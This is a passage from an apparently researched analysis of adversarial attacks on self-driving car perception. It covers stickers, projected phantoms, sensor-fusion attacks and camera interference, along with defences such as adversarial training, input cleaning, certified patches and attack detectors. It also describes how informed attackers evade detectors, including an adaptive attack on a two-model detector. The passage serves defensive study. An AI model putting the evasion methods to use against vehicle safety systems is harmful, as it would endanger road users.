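The low test speed also helped the cars, according to the study's own formulas. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. If the car gets one chance a second to memorise the sign, and the attack has a 90% chance of preventing this each time, the attack hides the sign for the whole distance 10% of the time at 5 mph (22 chances) and 66% of the time at 30 mph (four chances). A test at normal road speed could therefore have produced more successful attacks.

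The hiding formula suits a dashboard display better than automatic braking. Under this formula, an attack fails if the car detects the sign at any point before passing it, even in the last ten metres. A car that detects the sign that late can still display an icon, but it can't stop in time from 30 mph.

### Fooling the camera and lidar together

Sign readers in ordinary cars seem to rely mostly on the camera. Wang and colleagues found evidence of camera-based sign reading in 13 brands, 12 of which mentioned no other source of information in their manuals or on their websites. For solid obstacles, a robotaxi can compare camera data with lidar or radar data, so an attack on the camera alone may not be enough.

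How much a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the camera 90% of the time, and the lidar independently misses the pedestrian 5% of the time. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the car misses the pedestrian in only 4.5% of cases. If both sensors have to agree, it misses the pedestrian in 90.5%. But accepting a detection from either sensor also lets false obstacles through, which can cause phantom braking, while requiring agreement blocks most of them. Many modern systems instead learn how to weigh the sensors, which makes their response to a disagreement harder to predict.

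The 2026 *SoK* lists 59 attacks on object detection or localisation (working out the vehicle's own position), of which only 4 were tried on systems with sensor fusion. So for most of these attacks, nobody has shown whether fusion stops them.

The survey describes two ways to attack fusion. Cao and colleagues designed a physical object that misleads both the camera and the lidar, so the vehicle fails to detect it. This is possible because an object's shape affects both how it looks in the image and how it reflects laser pulses. Hallyburton and colleagues attacked only the lidar, but placed the false points where they would dominate the combined result. A second sensor therefore makes an attack harder but not impossible.

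### Tests on physical vehicles

Two studies from 2026 used real vehicles, but neither shows a full-size car driving into danger because of what its camera recorded.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* tested attacks on vehicles that a model was actually steering. The vehicles were small robots that followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second, with one camera as their only sensor. Each run had five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack. The only attack from outside the vehicle, a projector that cast false lane lines on the floor, shifted the steering by an average of 0.27 in the study's own units. PGD, the many-step attack on the image, shifted it by 0.42, and changing the steering command directly shifted it by 0.72.

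The PGD result combines the effect of the perturbations with the effect of steering from old images. The robot's own computer had to calculate the perturbations while driving, which cut the frame rate by 68.5%. The projector attack didn't reduce the frame rate, and it gives the clearest evidence in the study that changing the scene can alter a physical vehicle's steering. However, a robot with one camera is much easier to mislead than a car with several sensors.

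The second study, *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), ran three path-predicting models on a full-size Audi Q8 as it drove through intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany. Without an attack, the predicted path ended less than 10 centimetres from the car's true position. A one-step attack moved the end of the predicted path by 2 to 3 metres, and PGD moved it by about 5 to 8 metres.

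The attack behind these alarming figures didn't involve the cameras. The models worked from 97 numbers that described the car's motion, its lane and up to ten nearby road users, and the attacker could change each of them by up to 0.05 at the same time. That is 5 centimetres for a position in metres, or nearly 3 degrees for an angle in radians. A sticker or lamp couldn't control all these numbers so precisely, so the attacker would have to change them inside the car's software. The models' predictions also never controlled the car. The study shows that small errors can become large ones late in the system, but not that an attacker outside the car can cause the right small errors.

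### Interference on public roads

People do interfere with automated cars in traffic, often crudely. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A crowd in the city's Chinatown set fire to a Waymo car in February 2024, and people burned several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025.

Placing a cone on a car's bonnet takes the car out of service, so it is an attack on availability. It requires no adversarial pattern, and the car doesn't have to misperceive anything to stop, because the cone really is there.

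Some pranks come closer to an appearing attack. In a 2024 video, a Waymo car stopped for a man wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. A human can read that sign too, so the shirt resembles a projected phantom more than a computed pattern. The car may have stopped partly because a person was standing near the road.

An absence of reports about computed patterns in traffic would be weak evidence that nobody had tried them. The expected number of reports is roughly

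R = N × p × r

where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt changes what a car does, and r is the chance that somebody identifies the cause and makes it public. Suppose people made 100 attempts a year. If p were 6.67%, as in the commercial test, and r were 5%, there would be about one report every three years.

The value of r could easily be that low. A driver whose dashboard fails to show a speed limit has little reason to suspect a sticker. If a car runs a stop sign at an empty junction, there may be no crash to investigate. And when a driver-assistance system is involved in a crash, investigators may blame the driver for not watching the road.

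An absence of reports would be better evidence against frequent attacks that cause serious crashes, especially among robotaxis, because their operators record what the sensors detect and US regulators have required them to report crashes since 2021. But the absence of reports would still not show how often attempted attacks succeed, because nobody knows how many have been attempted.

### Overstated or undermeasured?

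The case that researchers have overstated the threat rests mainly on tests of complete systems. Published patterns failed in 28 of 30 combinations on production cars, and they also failed in the main 2023 simulation. Many of the more impressive results depend on full knowledge of the model or include as successes frames that the detector would have missed without an attack. Someone who wants to cause trouble can also cover the sign instead of using a pattern.

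The opposing argument is that these tests considered the wrong kind of attacker. Wang and colleagues took patterns designed for other models and tried each one unchanged. An attacker who owns the same type of car as the victim could keep trying patterns until one worked. Two of the six patterns worked on C2's stop-sign reader, and testing a whole car took only a little over two hours. In 2019, Morgulis and colleagues used a similar strategy, screening many candidate signs before driving past a few, and reported that their signs could consistently fool a production car's sign reader.

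The tests also left out some of the more promising attacks. Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the cars, although their formulas suggest that appearing attacks should be easier. They didn't use reflective patches, which later did much better against commercial sign readers. They also ran each combination only three times, and a pattern that worked in 63% of approaches would still fail all three about 5% of the time. They argue that more runs would probably have given the same results, since the car had several chances to detect the sign on every approach and the outcome never varied.

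The two cases are compatible because they concern different attackers. Someone who prints a published pattern and puts it on a random stop sign will probably fool few of the cars that pass, and the 6.67% average is a reasonable guide to their chances. Carmakers have more reason to worry about an attacker who has practised on one popular model, because that attacker may fool the model almost every time, and thousands of other cars may run the same software.

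## Why detect attacks instead of only hardening the model?

A carmaker can try to make attacks fail by changing the vision model or by cleaning its input. Engineers call this hardening. The carmaker can also add an attack detector, which judges during driving whether the images or the model's answers show signs of an attack. A car can have both, so the question is whether a hardened model still needs a detector. The argument that it does has five steps:

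1. Attackers differ in what they know, reach and spend, and nobody can list in advance everything they might try.
2. Some attacks need no access to the car, so protecting its computers doesn't prevent them.
3. Each way of hardening a model works against a limited class of attacks, so others will get through.
4. A deceived model may report high confidence, so nothing tells the car that its answer is wrong.
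5. A car that notices an attack can respond to it, and its maker can investigate and repair the weakness.

### How well the evidence supports the argument

Attackers range from passers-by with a printed sign to insiders with access to a carmaker's data. The history of the field suggests that nobody can list every attack in advance. Researchers began with stickers and went on to phantoms, reflective patches, heat lamps and tape on the lens, and a defence against stickers does little against most of these later attacks. Carmakers can still rule out some attacks, for example by fitting infrared filters.

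The claim that some attacks need no access to the car has the best support, because researchers have demonstrated such attacks on production vehicles. They changed what commercial systems did or displayed by projecting images of pedestrians and altering signs.

The evidence on confidence is more mixed. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues found that their digit-reading network was on average 97.6% confident in its wrong answers to altered images. But the altered stop sign in Vassilev and colleagues' simulation lowered the detectors' confidence. This doesn't weaken the argument much, because a low score usually doesn't trigger a warning either. The software drops the box, and the planner gets the same information as if there were no sign. Treating every low score as a warning would be impractical, since scores also depend on factors such as lighting. In an illustration by Gupta and Passerone,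 darkening the surroundings of a vehicle raised a general-purpose classifier's confidence in the same label from 12.03% to 72.57%.

The last step is mostly conditional, since noticing an attack helps only if the car notices in time and can respond safely. Some evidence comes from drones. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues cite SpecGuard, a system that detects false sensor signals and recovers from them 92% of the time, with a 15% loss in performance. Repairs can also work, though not always completely, as the retraining against road-style posters showed.

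That leaves the claim that hardening is always narrow, which researchers can test directly.

### Training on attacks

The best-known way to harden a model is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model while they train it:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is an attack, which searches for the permitted perturbation δ that most increases the loss L on each training image x. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. If the attack takes ten steps, each round of training needs about eleven passes through the network instead of one.

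A model hardened by adversarial training runs as fast as before, but it is usually less accurate on ordinary images. Gupta and Passerone also point to a loss of privacy, because adversarial training makes it easier to work out which images were in the training set.

The main weakness is that the inner search covers only the kinds of perturbation the engineers chose. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters on OpenPilot's distance estimates and on a YOLOv8 stop-sign detector. When they retrained the sign detector on images made with the 2017 sticker method, its mAP under the one-step gradient attack fell from 72.65 to 40.78. It found about as many of the real signs as before, but a third of the signs it reported were false.

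Training on several attacks worked better. For cars within 20 metres, a mixture of four kinds of altered image cut the average distance error under Auto-PGD from 34.45 metres to 5.84. But training only on images with random noise cut it to 7.43 metres, so much of the benefit may come from training on imperfect images in general.

After the mixed training, the model also placed cars that were 60 to 80 metres away about 43 metres too close when the image contained random noise. Under the three computed attacks, the average error at that distance was below 1.5 metres. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that training for close range harms accuracy farther away, but this conclusion depends heavily on the random-noise result.

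The study probably overstates how well adversarial training works, because it seems to have tested the retrained models on images designed to fool the original models. An attacker with full knowledge of a retrained model would compute new images to fool it.

### The RobustDet comparison

RobustDet (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022) hardens a detector by changing its design. It gives each layer several sets of filters, and a small extra network sets their mix for each image, whereas an ordinary convolutional network applies the same filters to every image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit applied RobustDet to their Faster R-CNN detector and ran the same PGD attack on the original and hardened versions, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table gives the mAP scores.

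| Detector | Ordinary images | Under attack | Large objects, ordinary images | Large objects, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.2 | 0.18 | 54.4 | 0.33 |
| With RobustDet | 19.8 | 6.2 | 36.7 | 11.9 |

Hardening lowered the detector's score on ordinary images by about a third. Under attack, the hardened detector still scored only a fifth of the standard detector's score without an attack.

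To see whether this trade is worthwhile, let q be the share of images that an attacker has altered. The two detectors have the same average score when

30.2 × (1 − q) + 0.18 × q = 19.8 × (1 − q) + 6.2 × q

which gives q ≈ 0.63. The hardened detector therefore has the better average only if attackers alter more than 63% of all the images the car takes. An average treats every image as equally important, and an attacker would pick the ones that matter most, but a car that sees worse on every ordinary drive is a high price for partial protection.

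RobustDet could probably do better than this. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit were promoting a rival method, an attack detector that compares the outputs of two models. They tested RobustDet with a different object detector and dataset than its designers used, and they concede that further tuning could improve both of its scores. The attack was also severe, because the attacker had full knowledge of the model and could change the whole image.

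Their headline comparison is even less fair. They report a "detection rate" of 99.9% for their own detector and 19% for RobustDet. The 99.9% is the share of altered images that their detector flagged, while the 19% is the share in which the hardened model's list of objects matched the real objects well enough. Flagging an image doesn't identify what is in front of the car, whereas a hardened model that gets the objects right lets the car keep driving. The speed comparison is more straightforward. On the same hardware, RobustDet processed 11 images a second and the pair of models processed 20.

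### Cleaning the input

Engineers can also process each image before the model receives it, without changing the model. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes fine noise but keeps edges. Reducing the bit depth rounds colours to fewer levels, so small changes disappear. Randomisation resizes or pads the image unpredictably, or adds noise, to disrupt the attacker's computed pattern. Diffusion repair uses an image generator to reconstruct what the picture probably looked like before the attack.

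Chen, Wang and colleagues tested all four. The distance columns show the average error under Auto-PGD. A negative number means the car ahead seemed closer than it was. The stop-sign column uses images altered with the sticker method.

| Defence | Error, car within 20 m | Error, car at 60–80 m | Stop signs found | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | 83.8% | None |
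| Median blurring | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | 83.6% | About 20 ms |
| Lower bit depth | 28.87 m | 0.94 m | 83.8% | About 20 ms |
| Randomisation | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | 81.3% | About 20 ms |
| Diffusion repair | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | 90.0% | 1–2 seconds |
| Mixed adversarial training, for comparison | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | 89.0% | None |

Blurring raised the stop-sign detector's mAP under random noise from 70.49 to 94.64. It did not help against stickers, probably because large black and white areas remain after blurring. Randomisation nearly removed the error for close cars but created a larger one for distant cars, which cover so few pixels that resizing can destroy their details.

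Diffusion repair gave the best results in two of the three columns, but a car travelling at 30 mph covers 13 to 27 metres in the time it takes to repair one image. This method wasn't designed for live video, so a faster version might be possible.

Attackers can also adapt to input cleaning. An attacker who knows that a car blurs its images can add the blur to the simulation they use to compute the pattern, just as they already allow for distance and light. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues rate the adaptability of input cleaning as low for this reason, and say that physical attacks often get past it.

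### Defences with a guarantee

Certified defences avoid the cycle of new attacks and new fixes by proving that no attack of a certain kind can succeed. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, does this for patch attacks on image classifiers. It covers part of the image with a mask, records the model's prediction, and repeats this with the mask in many positions. The positions overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

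If all the answers agree, the software accepts that answer. If one mask produces a different answer, the software keeps that mask in place and tries a second mask in every position. If the different answer stays the same under every second mask, the first mask has probably covered the patch, so the software accepts that answer. Otherwise it accepts the majority answer.

The guarantee applies to any image that the model classifies correctly with every possible pair of masks in place. For such an image, no single patch within the size limit can change the final answer, whatever its pattern or position, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Checking this condition requires knowing the right answer, so engineers can do it on test images but the car can't do it on the road.

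Lopez Pellicer and colleagues give the size limit as 2% of the image. In an image cropped to a stop sign 75 cm wide, that is a square about 11 cm wide. The guarantee doesn't cover a larger sticker, several stickers placed apart, a camouflaged car, a projected pedestrian or a flickering lamp. The masks also take time, because with 36 positions the model has to run at least 36 times for each image. Researchers have developed related guarantees for segmentation models and vehicle controllers, each with its own limits.

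The evidence therefore supports the claim that each preventive measure is narrow. But many attack detectors are narrow too. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues find that existing detectors often fail to generalise across types of attack. The limits of hardening are a reason to want a second line of defence, but they don't show that today's detectors are good enough to provide it.

### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

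Someone in charge of a carmaker's budget could accept all of this and still not buy a detector, because as far as anyone knows, cameras fail much more often from glare, fog or ordinary mistakes than from attacks. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 dangerous vision errors a year and attackers cause one of them. An extra sensor that prevents a tenth of all errors would prevent 100 a year, while a perfect attack detector would prevent one.

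Better models would also reduce accidents, and ordinary computer security protects the brakes and steering as well as the cameras. A detector that reacts only to attacks has neither benefit, may raise false alarms, and may fail against an attacker who has studied it.

This is a strong argument for buying the alternatives first, but a weaker one for having no detector at all, because each alternative leaves a gap. A lidar can't read the word on a sign, and a road sign carries no digital signature for the car to check. Extra sensors help only if the software checks whether they disagree and responds sensibly, which is already a form of detection. This check is also useful against accidental faults, since a dirty lens can make a camera and a lidar disagree, just as a heat lamp or a patch can.

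Attacks, unlike fog, could also quickly become more common, because one person who finds a pattern that works on a popular car can share it with thousands of others. The budget argument relies on attacks being rare, but nobody can measure well how often they happen while most cars can't detect them.

Hardening and detection can reinforce each other. If hardening stops 80% of attacks and a detector catches 70% of the rest, only 6% succeed undetected. This calculation assumes that attacks that beat the hardened model are no harder to detect than others. They may even be easier to detect, because Chen, Monteuuis and Petit found that their detector worked better against stronger perturbations, and a hardened model may force the attacker to use those.

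### What the rules require

Regulators have already accepted that vehicles should detect attacks, at least on their electronics. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the cybersecurity conditions for approving a new type of vehicle. The maker must install measures that "detect and prevent cyber-attacks", help the maker monitor threats, and provide data for investigating attacks. The maker must keep monitoring once the cars are on the road and report the results at least once a year. According to *UN Regulation No. 155* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, 58 parties to the underlying UN agreement were applying the regulation at the time of a 2023 vote. The United States is not a party to that agreement.

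It isn't clear that these duties cover a sticker on a stop sign. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker leaves every component untouched. Its long list of example threats includes dishonest staff, tampered updates, malicious messages inside the car and compromised parts, so it covers many of the attacks that require inside access. It doesn't mention altered signs, projected images or patterns on the road. Three entries come close:

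| Listed threat | Example or detail in the regulation | Why it fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed messages | False messages from other vehicles or positioning satellites | A road sign isn't an electronic message |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | No further example | Might cover a lamp or laser aimed at a camera, but hardly a sticker |
| Manipulating the information a sensor collects | A magnet held near a gearbox sensor | The listed remedy is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, and the attacker needs no access |

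An amendment that took effect in January 2024 improved the spoofing examples without adding any of these visual attacks.

But makers must also assess "any other relevant risk" and take proportionate measures against the risks they identify. An approval authority could reasonably argue that this includes deceptive signs, especially for a car with no driver, but UNECE's text doesn't clearly require that reading.

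ISO/SAE 21434, the main engineering standard, sets out how a company should find and manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. It leaves the choice of technology to the company, including whether to detect attacks or only harden the model. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the UN requirements map closely onto this standard. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including errors and poor performance in learned components. A misread sign is a safety problem whatever its cause, so a maker could use both ISO documents to justify work on attacks, though neither is itself a law.

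Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted new rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules require a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service than on strict tests with a pass mark. An authority could therefore ask how a robotaxi copes with a false stop sign, but a maker may not face a standard test for it.

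The version for countries that approve vehicle types is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the parties object. The cybersecurity requirements may still change, since a UN task force had a review of them on its September agenda (GlobalAutoRegs).

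## How do attack detectors work, and can an informed attacker evade them?

An attack detector measures something in the camera images or in the vision models' output, and raises an alarm when the measurement looks abnormal. Its detection rate is the share of attacks that set off the alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of ordinary images that do. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because one that always raises the alarm would catch every attack but also flag every ordinary image. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade it by keeping the measurement normal.

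### Image statistics and physical cues

The simplest detectors check image statistics, such as sharpness, noise and colour, for unusual values. Blur from an ultrasound attack removes sharp edges, so a measure of sharpness should catch it. These detectors should miss a projected pedestrian or a neatly printed sign with a false command, because the camera records both normally. They may also mistake fog or rain for an attack.

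Other detectors check physical cues. A real pedestrian has depth, is lit like the rest of the scene, and shifts against the background as the car moves, while a projected one is flat. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, whose phantom pedestrian slowed a Tesla, also proposed GhostBusters (2020), a group of small networks that assess a detected object's light, surface, surroundings and depth. PHADE (2024) is another phantom detector. The defence against false stereo distances described earlier also checks physical cues.

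Depth and lighting should not help a detector find an adversarial pattern on a real object. A stop sign with stickers is still a flat plate on a pole, and a camouflaged car still has the depth of a car. A detector that examines reported objects also can't catch an attack that hides a pedestrian, because the vision model never reports the pedestrian.

Comparing the camera's output with lidar or radar can fill that gap, because the other sensor may still detect a solid object that the camera system misses. The comparison will probably miss attacks that alter words, colours or painted lines, and attacks that fool both sensors in the same way.

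### Movement and context

Cars and pedestrians also move differently. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to detect attacks that change an object's label. Its detector, PercepGuard, uses a small network to classify each object from only the position, height and width of the series of boxes that the tracker has linked to it. If the network classifies the object as a car but the vision model labels it a person, PercepGuard raises an alarm. On recorded drives, it caught up to 99% of patch attacks, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

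PercepGuard doesn't use the pixels, so it can catch a wrong label whether a sticker, a screen or a projector caused it. But it covers only wrong labels, so it would miss a hidden object, which has no track to check, and a false object that moves as its label suggests. It would probably also miss a stop sign mislabeled as a speed-limit sign, since both are plates on poles and move through the image in the same way.

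Detectors can also miss small errors in position. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts objects' boxes slightly, so that the car mispredicts where the objects will go. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. The pattern in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* poses a similar problem, because the box around the patterned car drifts smoothly as the viewing angle changes, which makes the false movement consistent from frame to frame. The paper describes checks on consistency over time as a possible defence that would probably reduce the problem but not remove it.

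Context can help detect attacks where movement doesn't. In *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a language model reviews seven frames of the vision system's output, and the attack begins in the fourth. In three separate cases, a stop sign turns into a speed-limit sign, the box around the car ahead jumps into the left lane, and the car ahead becomes a stop sign. These errors are easy to recognise by comparison with the first three frames, which are correct. But a sticker would already be on the sign when the car arrived, so there might never be a correct frame.

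*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to sensor data, detecting spoofing while the vehicle is running by checking whether the data are consistent across space and time. It would probably miss false data that are consistent in both.

### Comparing two models

The attack detector that Chen, Monteuuis and Petit published in August 2026 checks for disagreement between two vision models that process the same image. One is an object detector, and the other is a segmentation model that marks outlines. The two models mostly find the same objects in ordinary images, but a perturbation computed to fool one usually affects the other differently.

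The software pairs a detection from one model with a detection from the other if the labels are the same and the areas overlap enough. Overlap here means the area the two detections share, divided by the total area they cover, and a typical minimum is 50%. If m is the number of matched pairs, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of objects the two models report, the shares of matched objects are

C₁ = m / N₁ and C₂ = m / N₂

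and the consistency score is their harmonic mean:

C = 2 × C₁ × C₂ / (C₁ + C₂)

Suppose the models report 10 and 8 objects, and 7 of them match. The shares are 0.7 and 0.875, and C is 0.78. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower share, which matters because an attack can make a model report many false objects. If the first model reported 100 objects instead of 10, with the same 7 matches, C would fall to 0.13, while an ordinary average of the two shares would be 0.47.

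The detector raises an alarm when C is below a chosen threshold. For one pair of models that Chen, Monteuuis and Petit tested, a threshold of 0.75 would cause false alarms, because the models also disagree about some ordinary images. A threshold of 0.2 would let some attacks through.

For the main test, they ran a 40-step PGD attack on each of the eleven models mentioned earlier, using 1,000 images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. They paired every object detector with every segmentation model, which gave 30 pairs, and rated each pair by its ROC-AUC. This is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher suspicion score from the attack detector than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. Every pair scored above 85%, most scored above 95%, and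 the best reached 99.9%.

The best pairs consisted of similar models, which is surprising because attacks transfer well between them. Similar models agree closely on clean images. An attack causes errors in both, but they detect different false objects, in different numbers and sizes. Dissimilar models agreed somewhat less on clean images and somewhat more on attacked ones, so the scores for clean and attacked images were harder to tell apart.

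A high AUC doesn't guarantee a good detection rate at a false alarm rate that a carmaker could accept. For example, two detectors could both have an AUC of 95% but make different errors. One catches 95% of attacks without any false alarms and misses the rest at any useful threshold. The other catches nothing until its false alarm rate reaches 5%, and then catches everything. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the first detector catches 95% of attacks and the second catches none.

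The score also covers the whole image, which could be a serious weakness against an attack on one object. Suppose both models find the same ten objects, including a stop sign. If an attack hides the sign from one model, the other nine objects still match, and C is 0.95. If the attack hides the sign from both models, C is 1. The PGD attack disrupted detections all over the image, so the main test doesn't show how well the detector would work when a single sign is missing. A carmaker could instead raise the alarm whenever only one model reports a stop sign, though this would probably cause more false alarms.

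Chen, Monteuuis and Petit tried one physical attack. They printed a stop sign with a pattern computed to fool their object detector and drove towards it from 50 metres away. At 25 and 20 metres, the object detector missed the sign but the segmentation model still found it, and the attack detector flagged the disagreement. It only logged the alert, and the car did not respond. This shows that the method can run in a vehicle and detect a printed attack, but the pattern targeted only one of the two models, and the report gives no detection rate.

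Two models that share a camera should also agree during many attacks that alter what the camera records. Both would probably mistake a convincing phantom for a real object, and both would misplace an object if tape on the lens shifted the image. In a test that Modas and colleagues describe, a laser pointed straight at a camera blinded it for about three seconds. Neither model would then detect any objects, so the score would be undefined, and the software would need a separate rule for a blinded camera.

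### AD²: a detector for end-to-end drivers

An end-to-end driver may not produce lists of objects to compare, so *AD²* (February 2026) presents a detector that needs only the camera images. The researchers first measured how much damage attacks on the cameras could do. They tested two end-to-end drivers, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator, where each steering or braking decision affects what the cameras record next. Both drivers combine cameras with lidar, but the attacks did not target the lidar.

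The researchers imitated two attacks that inject false signals into the camera hardware. One uses ultrasound to blur the image, as in *Poltergeist*, and the other uses electromagnetic interference to add coloured stripes. The third attack was digital and used faint perturbations to make a vision model report ghost objects. The attacker could not query the driver under attack.

Each drive received a score of up to 100, calculated as the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Hitting a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, hitting a pedestrian by 0.5, and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 36. The table gives some of the results. The ghost-object attack in these tests could change each colour value by at most 8 levels.

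| Attack on the cameras | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 4th frame | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects in every frame | 5.4 | 50.0 |
| Ghost objects in every 11th frame | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| Strong stripes in every frame | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Strong stripes in every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |
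| Strong stripes in every 11th frame | 21.6 | 100 |

Under continuous blur, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran 3 red lights in about two thirds of a 1.13-kilometre route, even though its lidar worked normally. Interfuser did better than Transfuser under several of the attacks. The researchers attribute this to a separate safety controller that checks Interfuser's decisions.

The other results are much noisier. Strong stripes in every frame stopped Transfuser almost immediately, but stripes in every fourth frame had no effect on its score. Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one, because without an attack it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The researchers used one route and apparently ran each setting once, so small differences between settings mean little. The results support the claim that attacks on cameras can cause crashes in closed-loop driving,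 but they are too noisy to rank the weaker attacks.

The AD² detector takes the latest images from three cameras with overlapping views, and the three images from the moment before. A small convolutional network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One transformer block then compares the three cameras, and another compares the two moments. The last layer classifies the input as normal, blur, ghost objects or stripes. The detector is separate from the driving model, so a carmaker could add it without changing that model.

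The researchers trained the detector on 11,210 samples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It classified every test sample correctly, including the 1,780 normal ones. A sharpness measure, tested for comparison, detected all the blurred samples, 12% of those with stripes and none of those with ghost objects. The detector takes only 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card.

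The detector's perfect score on three known attacks is little evidence that it would recognize a fourth. The test used a new route but the same simulator and kinds of attack as the training, and none of the detector's four possible outputs represents an unfamiliar attack. Comparing across cameras and over time may not explain its success, since CyberDet, an earlier detector built on a much larger network, classified 98.1% of the test samples correctly.

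AD² also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector. It argues that evading the detector would take very precise sound or radio patterns, which background noise would disturb. This is plausible for the blur and the stripes, but not for the ghost objects. An attacker who can change pixel values directly could compute a perturbation that fools both the driver and the detector.

### How ten detectors failed

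Similar assumptions have failed before. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples, using small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. It considered attackers who didn't know about the detector, who knew only how its designers had trained it, or who knew its parameters. Six of the ten methods were much less effective than believed even against unaware attackers, because the original tests had used weak attacks. Attackers who knew the parameters could defeat all ten.

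An informed attacker can often treat the classifier and the attack detector as one model. One of the ten defences retrained a digit classifier with an eleventh possible answer, "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it. An informed attacker can target a specific wrong digit, since an image that gets that answer can't also get the eleventh. This succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger than before. Where the attack detector was a separate network, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier in a single formula and attacked both together. Attackers without the exact parameters still succeeded against the eleven-answer defence 98% of the time by using a copy trained on different data.

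Another detector worked only because the digit images happen to have black borders, which perturbations usually brightened slightly. The detector had learned to recognise this brightening, so it failed on the photographs of everyday objects, which have no such borders.

The most resistant detector ran the classifier many times with some of its neurons randomly switched off, and flagged an image if the answers varied too much. It still caught 60% of the images altered by the first adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner found that their loss function was poorly suited to the optimisation, so they replaced it with one that rewarded fooling many randomly reduced versions of the classifier at once. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. The detector did force attackers to use perturbations about five times larger on the photographs, though people still couldn't see them.

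Carlini and Wagner recommend testing every new detector with strong attacks, including attacks designed to evade it, and reporting the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%. The evidence for AD² is incomplete by this standard. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit come closer, since they tested an adaptive attack and published ROC curves for it.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

A theorem presented at a conference in 2022 gives a more general reason to be sceptical. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust attack detector could use it to build a robust classifier. Suppose that a classifier with a built-in attack detector either gives the right label or rejects the image, for every perturbation up to size ε. Now take an image that an attacker has changed by at most ε/2, and do the following:

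1. Run the detector. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds, because the original image lies within that distance and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, which is within the detector's guaranteed range, so if the detector accepts it, the label is right. The resulting classifier resists every perturbation up to ε/2. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

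Researchers can use this to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy, when the best known classifier had 30% accuracy under perturbations of the same size. It is more likely that the designers of such a detector didn't attack it hard enough than that they made a breakthrough, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

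The theorem doesn't rule out a fast and robust detector, because the search in step 2 would take far too much computation to be practical. Tramèr replies that existing robust classifiers seem to lack data, not computing power, so a robust classifier would be surprising even if it were slow. The theorem also doesn't cover patches, because patch size doesn't behave like a distance in the way the proof requires. And it is less discouraging for a detector that also uses lidar, because such a detector would imply only that a classifier with lidar could be robust, which is easier to believe.

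### The adaptive attack on the two-model detector

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit tried to evade their own detector in two ways. Their joint attack raised the errors of both models at once but did nothing to make the errors agree. Their adaptive attack added a term for agreement:

L = β × L_con + (1 − β) × (L_det + L_seg)

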